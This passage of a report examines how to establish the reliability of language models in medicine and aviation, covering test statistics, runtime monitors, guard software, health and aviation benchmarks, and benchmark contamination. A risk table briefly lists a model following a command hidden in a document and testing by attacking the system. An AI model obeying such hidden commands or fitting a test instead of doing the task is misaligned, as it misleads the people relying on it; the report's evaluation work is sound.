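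Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program only in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. A hospital therefore can't simply adopt a figure that a language model's maker obtained elsewhere, for instance from tidy exam questions.

The cases must also be independent. If a tester produces 30,000 questions by rewording 300 originals 100 times each, the test may provide little more evidence than the 300 originals would. The overall failure rate can also be low while the rate in a small group is much higher. If 1 in 1,000 patients has a rare metabolic disease, a test of 30,000 typical patients will include about 30 of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those 30, the test rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent for that group.

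Finally, the formula applies to a single fixed system. Developers often find a failure, adjust the model's instructions and rerun the same cases until all of them pass. The product may well be better afterwards, but the clean result no longer supports a bound of 3/n, because the developers used those cases to make the changes.

Repeatedly fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Bloomfield and Rushby expect much the same of LLMs, with further training leaving huge numbers of individually rare defects. Removing a hundred of them may barely change the total.

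### Disciplined development as an alternative

Defenders of aviation's methods can reasonably reply that aviation never proved its software safe by testing alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the avionics standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that nobody could have confidence in the results. If disciplined development is good enough for flight controls, it may seem unfair to demand 30,000 trials without a failure from a tool that summarises notes.

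*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that investigators have not attributed any recorded commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. "Failure" here means only that the software did not do what its makers specified. This excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the flight-control software broadly followed a specification that allowed one faulty sensor to trigger repeated nose-down commands.

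*Bounding the Black Box* also overstates what DO-178 shows when it treats the standard as proof that a complex system can meet a verifiable threshold of one failure in a billion hours. Nobody measured such a rate in the software before approval, and its good record came later, from use.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that the aviation authorities required a very low failure probability, knew that nobody could prove it, and accepted an insufficient method instead. They also calculated how much a method's track record should count. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. In their 2011 article they complained that some people had used their argument to defend the existing standard, although there was still little hard evidence of how well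 its recommended practices worked.

Even if the reply is convincing for flight controls, it does not extend to LLMs. In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that disciplined development is mainly evidence about the chance that a program has no faults at all. A small program could conceivably have none if engineers have reviewed every line against a requirement, but nobody believes this of an LLM. For an LLM, evaluators always have to measure how often it will be wrong and in which cases.

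Companies that train LLMs can filter their data, document each training run and test for known dangers, and this discipline probably makes the models safer. But they learn how a training step changed a model's answers largely by testing the model, so the problem of sample size remains. Disciplined development is much more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that fetches the right manual for an aircraft's registration number, because engineers can write requirements for that program and trace its code in the usual way.

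Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out of the problem, both unappealing: lowering the reliability requirement to a level that engineers can test, or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that it never needs near-perfect software. They noted that under draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry, designers should not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Most proposals for using LLMs safely follow Littlewood and Strigini's approach.

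### Narrowing the task and fixing the version

Narrowing the task can restore some of the missing requirements. Lufthansa Technik's logbook tool, for example, chooses each defect's chapter from a fixed list. Experts can agree on the right chapter for thousands of old entries, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any answer that isn't on the list. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that some narrow machine-learning systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional development assurance up to level C.

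The surrounding software has to enforce the restriction. Telling a model to "answer only questions about corrosion" makes other answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the model processes the instruction as more text. Even with that restriction, the input is still free text, so a mechanic may describe a leak in a way that no test entry did, and the tool may then choose a valid but wrong chapter.

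In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University narrowed the model's job in a different way. They turned 68,681 US accident records into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which company made which aircraft. An LLM translates the user's question into a database query, and the system bases its answer on the records that come back, which makes the answer much easier to trace.

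The team measured, among other things, whether the LLM's queries had valid syntax, but a query with valid syntax can still retrieve the wrong records. The same aircraft may appear in the records as "B737-800" or "Boeing 737-800". The software flags likely duplicates but leaves people to merge them. If nobody does, a safety analyst who searches for one name could get a fully sourced list that omits the accidents recorded under the other.

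If a company keeps using the same model version, its test results still describe the model in use. The most reliable way to do this is to run the model on its own computers, as Airbus can under its agreement with Mistral. A customer of an online service depends on the supplier to keep the old version available and not to alter the software that runs it. However, a fixed version keeps its faults, and its knowledge becomes outdated. If the product uses retrieval, its answers can still change whenever someone updates the documents it searches. Zietsman therefore suggests deciding in advance how large a change to the documents should trigger a new evaluation.

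### Checking the outputs

Another approach is to have something else, often a second model, check each answer. If two models each miss a dangerous drug interaction in 1 case out of 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in 1 case out of 10,000. If the second model misses half of the cases that the first one misses, both will miss it in 1 case out of 200.

Aviation researchers faced the same problem when they hoped to get reliable results by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But they warned that engineers cannot justify the assumption of independence by experiment. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once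 in 10 million hours, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no shared failure and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Experiments with less reliable programs showed that separately written versions of a program do tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson, whose work Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that this happens because programmers make similar mistakes and because some inputs are harder for everyone. Both reasons probably apply to LLMs, whose makers train them on much of the same public text. A second model can still catch many of the first model's errors, but developers have to measure how many.

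Runtime monitors check a system while it runs. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that they suit LLMs because engineers cannot verify a model's internal reasoning in advance but can observe its output. The simplest monitors block forbidden words or patterns. Others enforce rules specific to the subject, and can make the model try again or give no answer. Ferrando also proposes monitors that would predict unsafe outputs, though this is more a research plan than an available safeguard.

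A monitor works best where ordinary software can recognise the error. It can compare a dose with a maximum, or check that every runway closure in the original notices also appears in the summary. It is much harder to write a rule that detects when a discharge letter makes a worrying symptom sound minor. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that LLM-based systems cannot be dependable without external checking, but concede that the checker will often need AI as well. They want such checkers to differ from the system being monitored and to be demonstrably more reliable.

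To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of an LLM's dangerous errors, a tester needs about 300 such errors, and the monitor must catch every one. If the LLM makes one dangerous error in 1,000 answers, the tester must check about 300,000 answers to find that many. Planting errors is quicker, but they may be easier to catch than the model's own. Having a doctor or mechanic check the output raises a similar question about how many errors they catch.

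### Letting a simpler component override the model

The strongest proposals give final control to a component simple enough for engineers to verify. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested a version of this approach, called a safety net, on two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Such systems use a large table that gives the right manoeuvre for each combination of positions, headings and other values. The full tables are too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers train a small neural network to reproduce them.

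The team ran the network on every entry in the table and stored each entry the network got wrong. In their best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries. In use, the software first looks for the current situation among the stored exceptions and uses the network only if it finds no match. The combined system gives the correct output for every entry and takes up far less memory than the original table.

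The guarantee requires a finite table of right answers before training starts. It covers only the points in the table, so engineers have to deal separately with the values in between. Nobody has a table of every question a patient might ask, with the correct reply to each. Mathematical proof of the network's behaviour is not a substitute, because the methods Christensen and colleagues review are practical only for small networks or limited properties.

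With an LLM, the simpler component usually has to be a set of limits on what the model can do. In a prescription service, the model could talk to the patient and propose a renewal, while conventional software refuses the renewal if the patient has no recent kidney test or if there is a listed drug interaction. Engineers can verify those rules. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of such guards because using it could make their behaviour impossible to verify. It also warns that a guard and the component it monitors can fail together if they rely on similar input data.

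In the prescription service, the guard could easily fail along with the LLM. If the LLM reads the kidney result from a scanned letter and passes it to the guard, a misread number will get past both. The guard needs to take the result directly from the laboratory. Even then, it protects patients only against dangers that someone has written a rule for, so a patient who mentions a new symptom in the chat still depends on the model to recognise that it matters.

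An override also needs a safe fallback. A crew that loses its decision aid still has its training and checklists, and a blocked prescription can go to a doctor, if one is available before the patient's tablets run out. A health chatbot that refuses to answer a question about chest pain may leave the user with no advice, so its fallback would have to tell them how to get urgent help.

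## Tests on medical questions and simulated cases

A health chatbot can send someone to an emergency department only if the model recognises the emergency. Researchers can test this without risk to patients by giving the model written cases and comparing its answers with those of doctors. The tests are quick enough to repeat for every new model, but the results depend heavily on who decides the correct answers and on the scoring method.

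### Three ways to judge an answer

The FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, compare three methods: fixed test sets, expert judgement, and using one model to judge another.

In a fixed test set, every model answers the same questions and is scored by a rule chosen in advance. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Such tests are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but a doctor seeing a patient has no list of answers to choose from. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which models that did well on MedQA struggled with more complex cases, modelled on the practical exams that medical students take.

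Expert judgement comes closest to clinical work. In one study that Garcia and colleagues describe, clinicians compared AI-written reports on 246 chest X-rays with reports by radiologists, without knowing which were written by AI. A radiologist may notice that a report is misleading even though every sentence in it is accurate. But experts' time is expensive, and qualified experts disagree. If two doctors disagree about whether a case needs an ambulance or an appointment, the answer counted as correct depends on which doctor the researchers asked.

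A model judges answers much faster and more cheaply than a panel of doctors, but it tends to rate longer answers and its own answers more highly. A developer therefore has to show that the model's ratings match those of experts, and recheck this periodically. Garcia and colleagues conclude that for safety-critical products, model judges could complement human experts but not replace them.

### HealthBench and its latest scores

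In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its newest broadly available model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians. The test is a newer relative of HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 and which combines all three methods of evaluation.

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build the original benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It is a fixed set of 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, with about 48,000 marking criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, checks each answer against the criteria. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with those of doctors, but the model may still favour the style of other OpenAI models.

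The table gives OpenAI's scores for three of its models, adjusted for the length of their answers. The Hard version contains the more challenging conversations, and the Consensus version uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
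| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Adjusting scores for length matters because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, so its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. The test set-up can also affect scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's figures 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests.

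Scores on the original HealthBench have almost stopped rising. In earlier results from OpenAI, not adjusted for answer length, its o3 model scored 59.8 and the older GPT-4o scored 32.0. Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9. Differences in answer length or changes in marking may explain why this is lower than o3's score, so it isn't evidence that Astra gives worse medical advice. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

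A model can lose points for leaving out a useful follow-up question or for overlooking a heart attack, and the total score doesn't show which. A score of 58 therefore doesn't mean that 42 percent of the answers were dangerous.

### Omissions in long medical records

On the *MLCR-AA* test, the most accurate late-2026 models rarely contradicted a medical record, but even they often left out something important. The company Wisedocs created the test, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ran it. Models have to combine information from long, fragmented records, as people do when they review insurance claims. An answer passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record.

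Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate on the harder questions, at 43.9 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9 percent, but its pass rate was not among the top three. If accuracy here means the share of answers without a contradiction, more than half of Sol's answers must have been accurate but incomplete.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest share of answers that covered everything required, at 64.8 percent, but only 41.7 percent of its answers passed. So about 23 percent were complete but contained a claim that contradicted the record. A hospital choosing a model to summarise charts would have to decide whether leaving out a patient's blood thinner is worse than listing the wrong dose.

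These results come from models on their "Max" setting, which lets them reason the longest before answering. Most people use much faster settings. OpenAI ran the safety evaluations for its August 2026 models at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use. A top score on a public ranking may therefore come from a slower and more expensive product than the one most people use.

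### How averages hide dangerous errors

Suppose a marking scheme gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point each for nine other things, such as a clear explanation and a friendly tone. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets 9 points out of 14, or 64 percent, so it looks like a decent answer with room for improvement.

An average score over many cases can hide rare but dangerous errors. One model might score 65 on every case in a set of 1,000, while another scores 66 on 985 cases and zero on the other 15. Their averages are almost identical, but the second model may have given dangerous advice in those 15 cases. If an error is rare enough, the test set may not contain an example of it.

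Combining several tests into one score averages the results further. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a score of 58. Half of the index comes from general tests of reasoning, office work and using business software. The test of whether a model avoids making up answers to health questions counts for 10 percent, so a model could drop from a perfect score to zero on it and lose only 10 points overall. Artificial Analysis advises that results on individual tests may be more informative for a specific use.

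To find dangerous errors, such as a missed emergency, researchers have to count them separately from minor faults, such as a clumsy sentence. They also have to include omissions and grade errors by the harm they could do.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, which can inflate its score. A developer can remove exact copies of a test from the data but may miss a web page that discusses the same case in different words. HealthBench has been public since 2025, so later models could have trained on it. Garcia and colleagues point out that such leaks are hard to identify because training data is difficult to trace.

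A test can lose value even if none of its questions leak into the training data. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best HealthBench score, it partly selects for how well the model fits the quirks of that test.

Researchers can look for these problems by changing the questions slightly and seeing whether the scores fall. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtle changes to a well-known programming test lowered performance by an average of 39.4 percent across 51 models. Some of the changed questions may have been harder, but such a large drop suggests that many of the models were too closely fitted to the original test.

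Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking the testers' answer key. OpenAI, which uses both public and private tests, found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its private tests much better than gains on the older versions of HealthBench did.

### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

In January 2026, two days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it told people to seek care soon enough (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used the ordinary website, which was then running a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote each case as a message from a patient and asked the chatbot to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

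Three physicians independently chose the right level for each case and then resolved their disagreements. The main analysis covered 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and once without. The team varied details such as the patient's race and gender to produce 16 variants of each version, for 960 answers in total. The table shows results for the half of the scenarios that had a single correct level.

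| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

The widely discussed finding that the chatbot missed 52 percent of emergencies rests on only two scenarios. Its advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

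Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. The chatbot got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, it missed 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Neither this figure nor the 52 percent for the other two emergencies is a reliable estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, since a different choice of scenarios could have given a very different result.

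The 128 correct answers are also weaker evidence than correct answers to 128 independent cases would be, because they are variations on four scenarios. If those four were a random sample of classic emergencies, the result would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chatbot fails on at most about 53 percent of such emergencies (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

The asthma result still reveals a serious weakness. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, those results pointed to impending respiratory failure. The chatbot usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and several of its explanations noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In one of the diabetes answers, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which would have counted as correct on a test of diagnosis alone, but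 it still recommended the same delay.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test format contributed to the failures. The prompt told the chatbot to choose one letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In models whose weights are public, the paper reports that internal patterns linked to medical content were active while the model processed the case, but not when it chose the letter.

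The critics are right that the 52 percent figure partly depends on the format, and a good adviser would ask a wheezing patient some questions. But some of the chatbot's written explanations were too reassuring in themselves. One advised a patient with ketoacidosis, who already needed emergency care, to seek it sooner if persistent vomiting developed.

OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the January figures do not describe the current product. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. The company released another update in August. Rerunning the asthma case on each new version would show whether this weakness remains.

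### Mental health cases

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one safety test. Anthropic (2026) gave the model single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, such as asking for a calorie target below a safe level. When developers' software accessed the models directly, 95.64 percent of Opus 5.5's responses were harmless, compared with 96.89 percent for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own chat product, the difference was within the margin of error. The test also included harmless questions about nutrition and recovery, to check that the model was not simply refusing everything, and Opus 5.5 refused none of them.

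Some dangers appear only in longer conversations. OpenAI therefore simulates difficult users who talk to the model at length about mental health or self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a conversation still scores 98 percent if one of the model's 50 messages encourages self-harm and the rest comply. OpenAI also grades the messages against its own policies, so the test cannot reveal dangers that those policies don't cover.

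Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably identify its worst errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on messages describing psychiatric problems, some written from a relative's point of view. The chatbots chose one of four levels of urgency for each message and rated their confidence. They rated an emergency as less urgent 23 times, each time with high confidence. About 96 percent of all 1,665 confidence ratings were high. A nurse who reviewed only the answers with lower confidence would have seen none of those 23 errors.

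### Repeating or changing the same case

In its original work on HealthBench, OpenAI asked each model the same question 16 times and found that the worst score could be a third lower than the average, according to TechRound. A patient usually asks once and cannot tell whether the answer is one of the bad ones.

Ramaswamy and colleagues added an anchoring remark to some variants of their cases. Such a remark suggests a conclusion in advance, as when a patient says a friend thinks it is nothing serious. In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 percent of answers with such a remark and 3.3 percent without one.

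The team found no statistically significant effect of race or gender, but there were too few errors to rule out a large one. For clear cases that needed prompt care, the data were consistent with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of a dangerous delay.

When given test results, the chatbot correctly advised staying at home in 66 percent of the mild cases, up from 5 percent without them. But in the diabetes scenario, it missed 5 of 16 emergencies when it had the results and none when it didn't.

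The most worrying change involved suicide risk. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis notice in all 16 variants of a scenario in which the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. When the researchers added laboratory values and vital signs, the notice appeared in none of the 16. In another scenario, adding such data increased the number of notices from 7 to 16. Across all seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in only 41 of 224 conversations.

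Testing only one version of a case could have given a misleading result. A tester who tried only the short version of the first scenario would have concluded that the notice worked perfectly.

### Testing a product as well as a model

The crisis notice is part of the ChatGPT product, so testing the underlying model alone might not have revealed the problem. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a way to test a whole product. Its example is an assistant built into clinical research software to help staff use it. The assistant must not give medical advice. The table summarises the six risks Zhou identifies, with failures and tests for this assistant.

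| Risk | Example of a failure | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Mixing old and current instructions, or skipping a step | Compare answers with facts that experts have marked as required |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Commenting on a patient's treatment | Ask forbidden questions and check that the assistant refuses or redirects |
| Loss of privacy or security | Revealing an identifier from a record | Plant invented identifiers and try to extract them |
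| Bias | Giving large academic centres fuller guidance than small sites | Change only the description of the site and compare the answers |
| Instability | Refusing less reliably after a model update | Rerun a fixed set of tests after every change |
| Deliberate misuse | Following a command hidden in a document | Attack the system and keep each successful attack as a permanent test |

Zhou also divides the product into three layers. The first filters inputs and outputs, the second fetches documents and assembles the prompt, and the third controls what users see and what the software records. This division helps developers find the cause of a failure. For instance, if the assistant gives the wrong dates for a study visit, the second layer may have fetched an old version of the study plan.

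The fixed set of tests is probably the most useful part for companies that depend on a supplier's model. Zhou recommends running it whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or a major part of the document collection changes. He also suggests shadow deployment, in which the assistant runs on live questions while staff keep working without its answers.

Zhou's framework is a plan for testing, and he gives no measured results for the assistant. He sets no pass marks, so two companies could run the same tests and reach different decisions. Some of the automatic checks could easily miss bad answers. For example, a check that looks for refusal phrases could pass an answer that begins "I can't give medical advice, but" and then recommends a dose. Zhou expects experts to review unclear cases, which brings back the cost that automation was meant to avoid.

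### What test sets can and cannot establish

Test sets give the most conclusive evidence when a model fails. The tested version of ChatGPT Health missed an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, so nobody could reasonably have relied on it to recognise a similar one. Good results can rule out frequent errors if the cases are new, independent and similar to those the product will handle. Repeating the test after an update can also show that a model has lost an ability.

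A good score does not establish that the product improves care. In the psychiatric study, every message had to include all the clinical facts needed to choose the right level of urgency. A real patient may not mention the four uses of the inhaler, or may not know that they matter, and then the outcome depends on whether the model asks. The patient also has to understand and follow the advice. A doctor who reads the answer first may correct an error or be misled by it.

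Test sets also do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Sending most people with mild symptoms to a doctor could delay care for sicker patients where appointments are scarce, though it might be harmless where there are plenty. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test is how these systems perform in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians are still better.

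## Tests on aviation tasks and safety documents

Most published tests of LLMs on aviation work use simulations or constructed examples, and most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Researchers have tried LLMs as air traffic controllers, copilots, maintenance advisers and reviewers of safety documents. In several of these tests, software or another model marked the answers, and qualified staff checked few or none of them.

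### Checking what pilots repeat back

Pilots repeat a controller's instruction over the radio so the controller can catch a misunderstanding. For example, a controller might say "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER", which means climbing to about 35,000 feet once past a point called RIVER. If the pilot repeats only "climb to flight level 350", the aircraft may climb too early and come too close to other traffic.

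In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs notice such errors. They made 1,000 written readbacks from real instructions, 100 of each of ten kinds. Three kinds are correct, and seven contain an error such as a wrong altitude, a confused callsign or a missing condition. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it is to miss each type of information and reviewed the error categories. The models had to decide whether each readback was correct and how dangerous any error was.

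| Model | Preparation | Right about whether there was an error | Right risk level | Risk rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 79.4% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 77.4% | 64.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rules and examples in the prompt | 89.6% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 70.6% | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extra training | 94.4% | 93.6% | 8.0% |

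Since 700 of the 1,000 readbacks contain an error, a program that marked every readback as wrong would score 70 percent in the first results column. The six models that the team tested without preparation did only slightly better, scoring 71 to 79 percent. Extra training on similar examples raised the scores of three small models to between 93 and 95 percent.

Training also made Llama rate the risk too low more often, in 80 cases compared with 31 before, probably because the untrained model rated almost everything as dangerous. GPT-4o mini underrated the risk in 459 readbacks, about two-thirds of those with an error. Missing conditions, such as "after RIVER", were among the hardest errors to judge.

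Chang and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate performance on live traffic, where most readbacks are correct. Suppose 1 in 100 readbacks is wrong, and a checker misjudges 5 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch 95 of the 100 errors but also raise 495 false alarms. About five out of six alarms would then be false, and controllers might soon ignore them.

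In a second test, models had to extract the instruction and its details from 500 real radio transmissions annotated by five controllers. The team scored answers so that correct minor details would not mask a serious error. An answer scores about 10^(−5f), where f is the fraction of the instruction's total importance carried by the details it misses. For example, an answer that gives flight level 250 instead of 240 misses a detail carrying about a third of the importance, so it scores 0.02, compared with 0.68 under an ordinary weighted average.

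GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models when given no examples, scored 0.74 on a standard measure of extraction and 0.54 on a stricter one. It got every action and required detail right in 44 percent of transmissions. The stricter measure matched controllers' ratings better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.44 for the standard measure.

### Acting as the controller

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested nine models as the controller for one real flight, a small Cessna's tour of San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's transmissions one at a time and answered each one. GPT-5.5 scored 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for both proper callsign use and concision, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. These averages overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 scored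 only the replies most similar to what the real controller said.

A human expert rescored 180 replies and gave them about a point more than GPT-5.5 had, but agreed that correctness was the main weakness. The expert could see GPT-5.5's marks while scoring, which probably increased the agreement. The models also had no radar picture or live weather data, so they sometimes lacked information that a human controller would have needed too.

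The most detailed instructions to the models produced the worst results. The team wrote these instructions, which contained many prohibitions, after a pilot identified errors in earlier replies. Models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an actual instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one case, a model missed the moment to hand the pilot over to the next controller.

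When the researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the real controller's, most of this decline disappeared. But the models then invented more winds and pressure settings, apparently because they were imitating a controller who gave real ones. Testing only single replies would have missed the "Roger" problem. The pilot's side was a fixed transcript, so the test couldn't show whether a real pilot would have questioned a bad instruction.

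Other researchers have asked LLMs to keep simulated aircraft apart. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), the best system resolved 119 of 120 conflicts involving up to four aircraft. With one failure in 120, the true failure rate could be almost 4 percent, even if the simulated conflicts were a fair sample of real ones. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), extra training reduced near-collisions between simulated small drones, whether LLMs controlled both drones or one followed fixed rules. The researchers ran ten simulations per configuration, which is enough to compare training methods but far too few to measure rare collisions.

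These studies measure success in their own simulations, without a pass mark from human practice. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) instead assesses AI agents against the curriculum for trainee controllers. Any kind of AI could be assessed this way, not only a language model. An aviation authority would find a pass easier to interpret than a similarity score, although a trainee who passes also has ordinary human judgement that the exam did not need to test.

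There is less evidence on notices to pilots and weather reports. Ghazanfari and colleagues mention NASA research on classifying and interpreting notices. They also mention a study in which models that process text and images combined radio calls, weather reports, aircraft tracks and charts to spot danger near airports without a control tower. That study reported a score above 0.85 out of 1 for telling normal situations from dangerous ones. Neither piece of research shows how often a summary of 40 notices would omit a closed runway.

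### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

In an emergency, one pilot usually flies while the other monitors the instruments and operates the systems. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs in the second role, using a software model of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44. Its 73 tasks included restarting a failed engine in flight. The LLM could read instruments and move switches, and software checked the outcome against rules from each aircraft's handbook. To succeed, the LLM had to reach every goal without breaking a safety rule. Any violation counted as a failure, even if the LLM later corrected it.

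GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 12 models, completing the task in 72.6 percent of runs. Each model attempted every task three times, and Sol succeeded on all three attempts in 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4 percent. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been about 38 percent. Sol therefore succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. This matters to a crew because their next emergency may be one that the model repeatedly fails to handle.

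Across all models, 1,604 runs failed. In about two-thirds of these, the model achieved the critical goals but left other required steps undone. In another 516, it missed a critical goal, and in the remaining 20, it completed the task but broke a safety rule. Models sometimes omitted a step they had completed in another run of the same task. They also gave reasons that sounded sensible for aircraft in general but conflicted with the handbook for the specific aircraft.

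The models had no handbook or checklist to consult, whereas a real crew would have both. The test therefore measures how well the models reproduce and apply information about these aircraft from their training. It does not show how an assistant with the correct checklist would perform, but it suggests that a pilot should not ask a general chatbot to produce an emergency procedure without one.

According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the European JARVIS project tested a cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. The pilots went through three situations (taxi and take-off, cruise, and preparation for landing), once with the assistant and once without. Researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they decided, and studied their workload and situational awareness.

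CORDIS describes the assistant as AI-based but doesn't say whether it contains a language model. The assistant followed the pilots' conversations with controllers, which requires speech recognition but not necessarily an LLM. The team was still analysing the results when CORDIS described the study. With 21 pilots, the researchers can detect a large change in workload but not a rare dangerous error. Even if the assistant misled none of them, it could still mislead as many as 13 percent of pilots overall.

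### Maintenance questions

The largest of these test sets covers aircraft maintenance. For *CAMB*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) collected questions from textbooks, exams, manuals and real fault cases, and tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. In the last task, a model had to use the troubleshooting history to suggest the next likely causes of a fault.

| Task | Items in the data | Best score | Best model |
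|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 7,969 | 68.9% | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
| Naming the faulty aircraft system | 100 | 84% | Kimi K2 |
| Matching a fault with a manual entry | 5,984 pairs | 86.9% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Open questions | 202 | 61.9 out of 100 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
| Finding the next likely causes | 50 | 58 out of 100 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |

The matching scores are misleadingly high because three-quarters of the pairs in the data do not match. A program that always answered "no match" would score 75 percent. Eight of the 13 models scored below that, including Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which was best at three of the other tasks.

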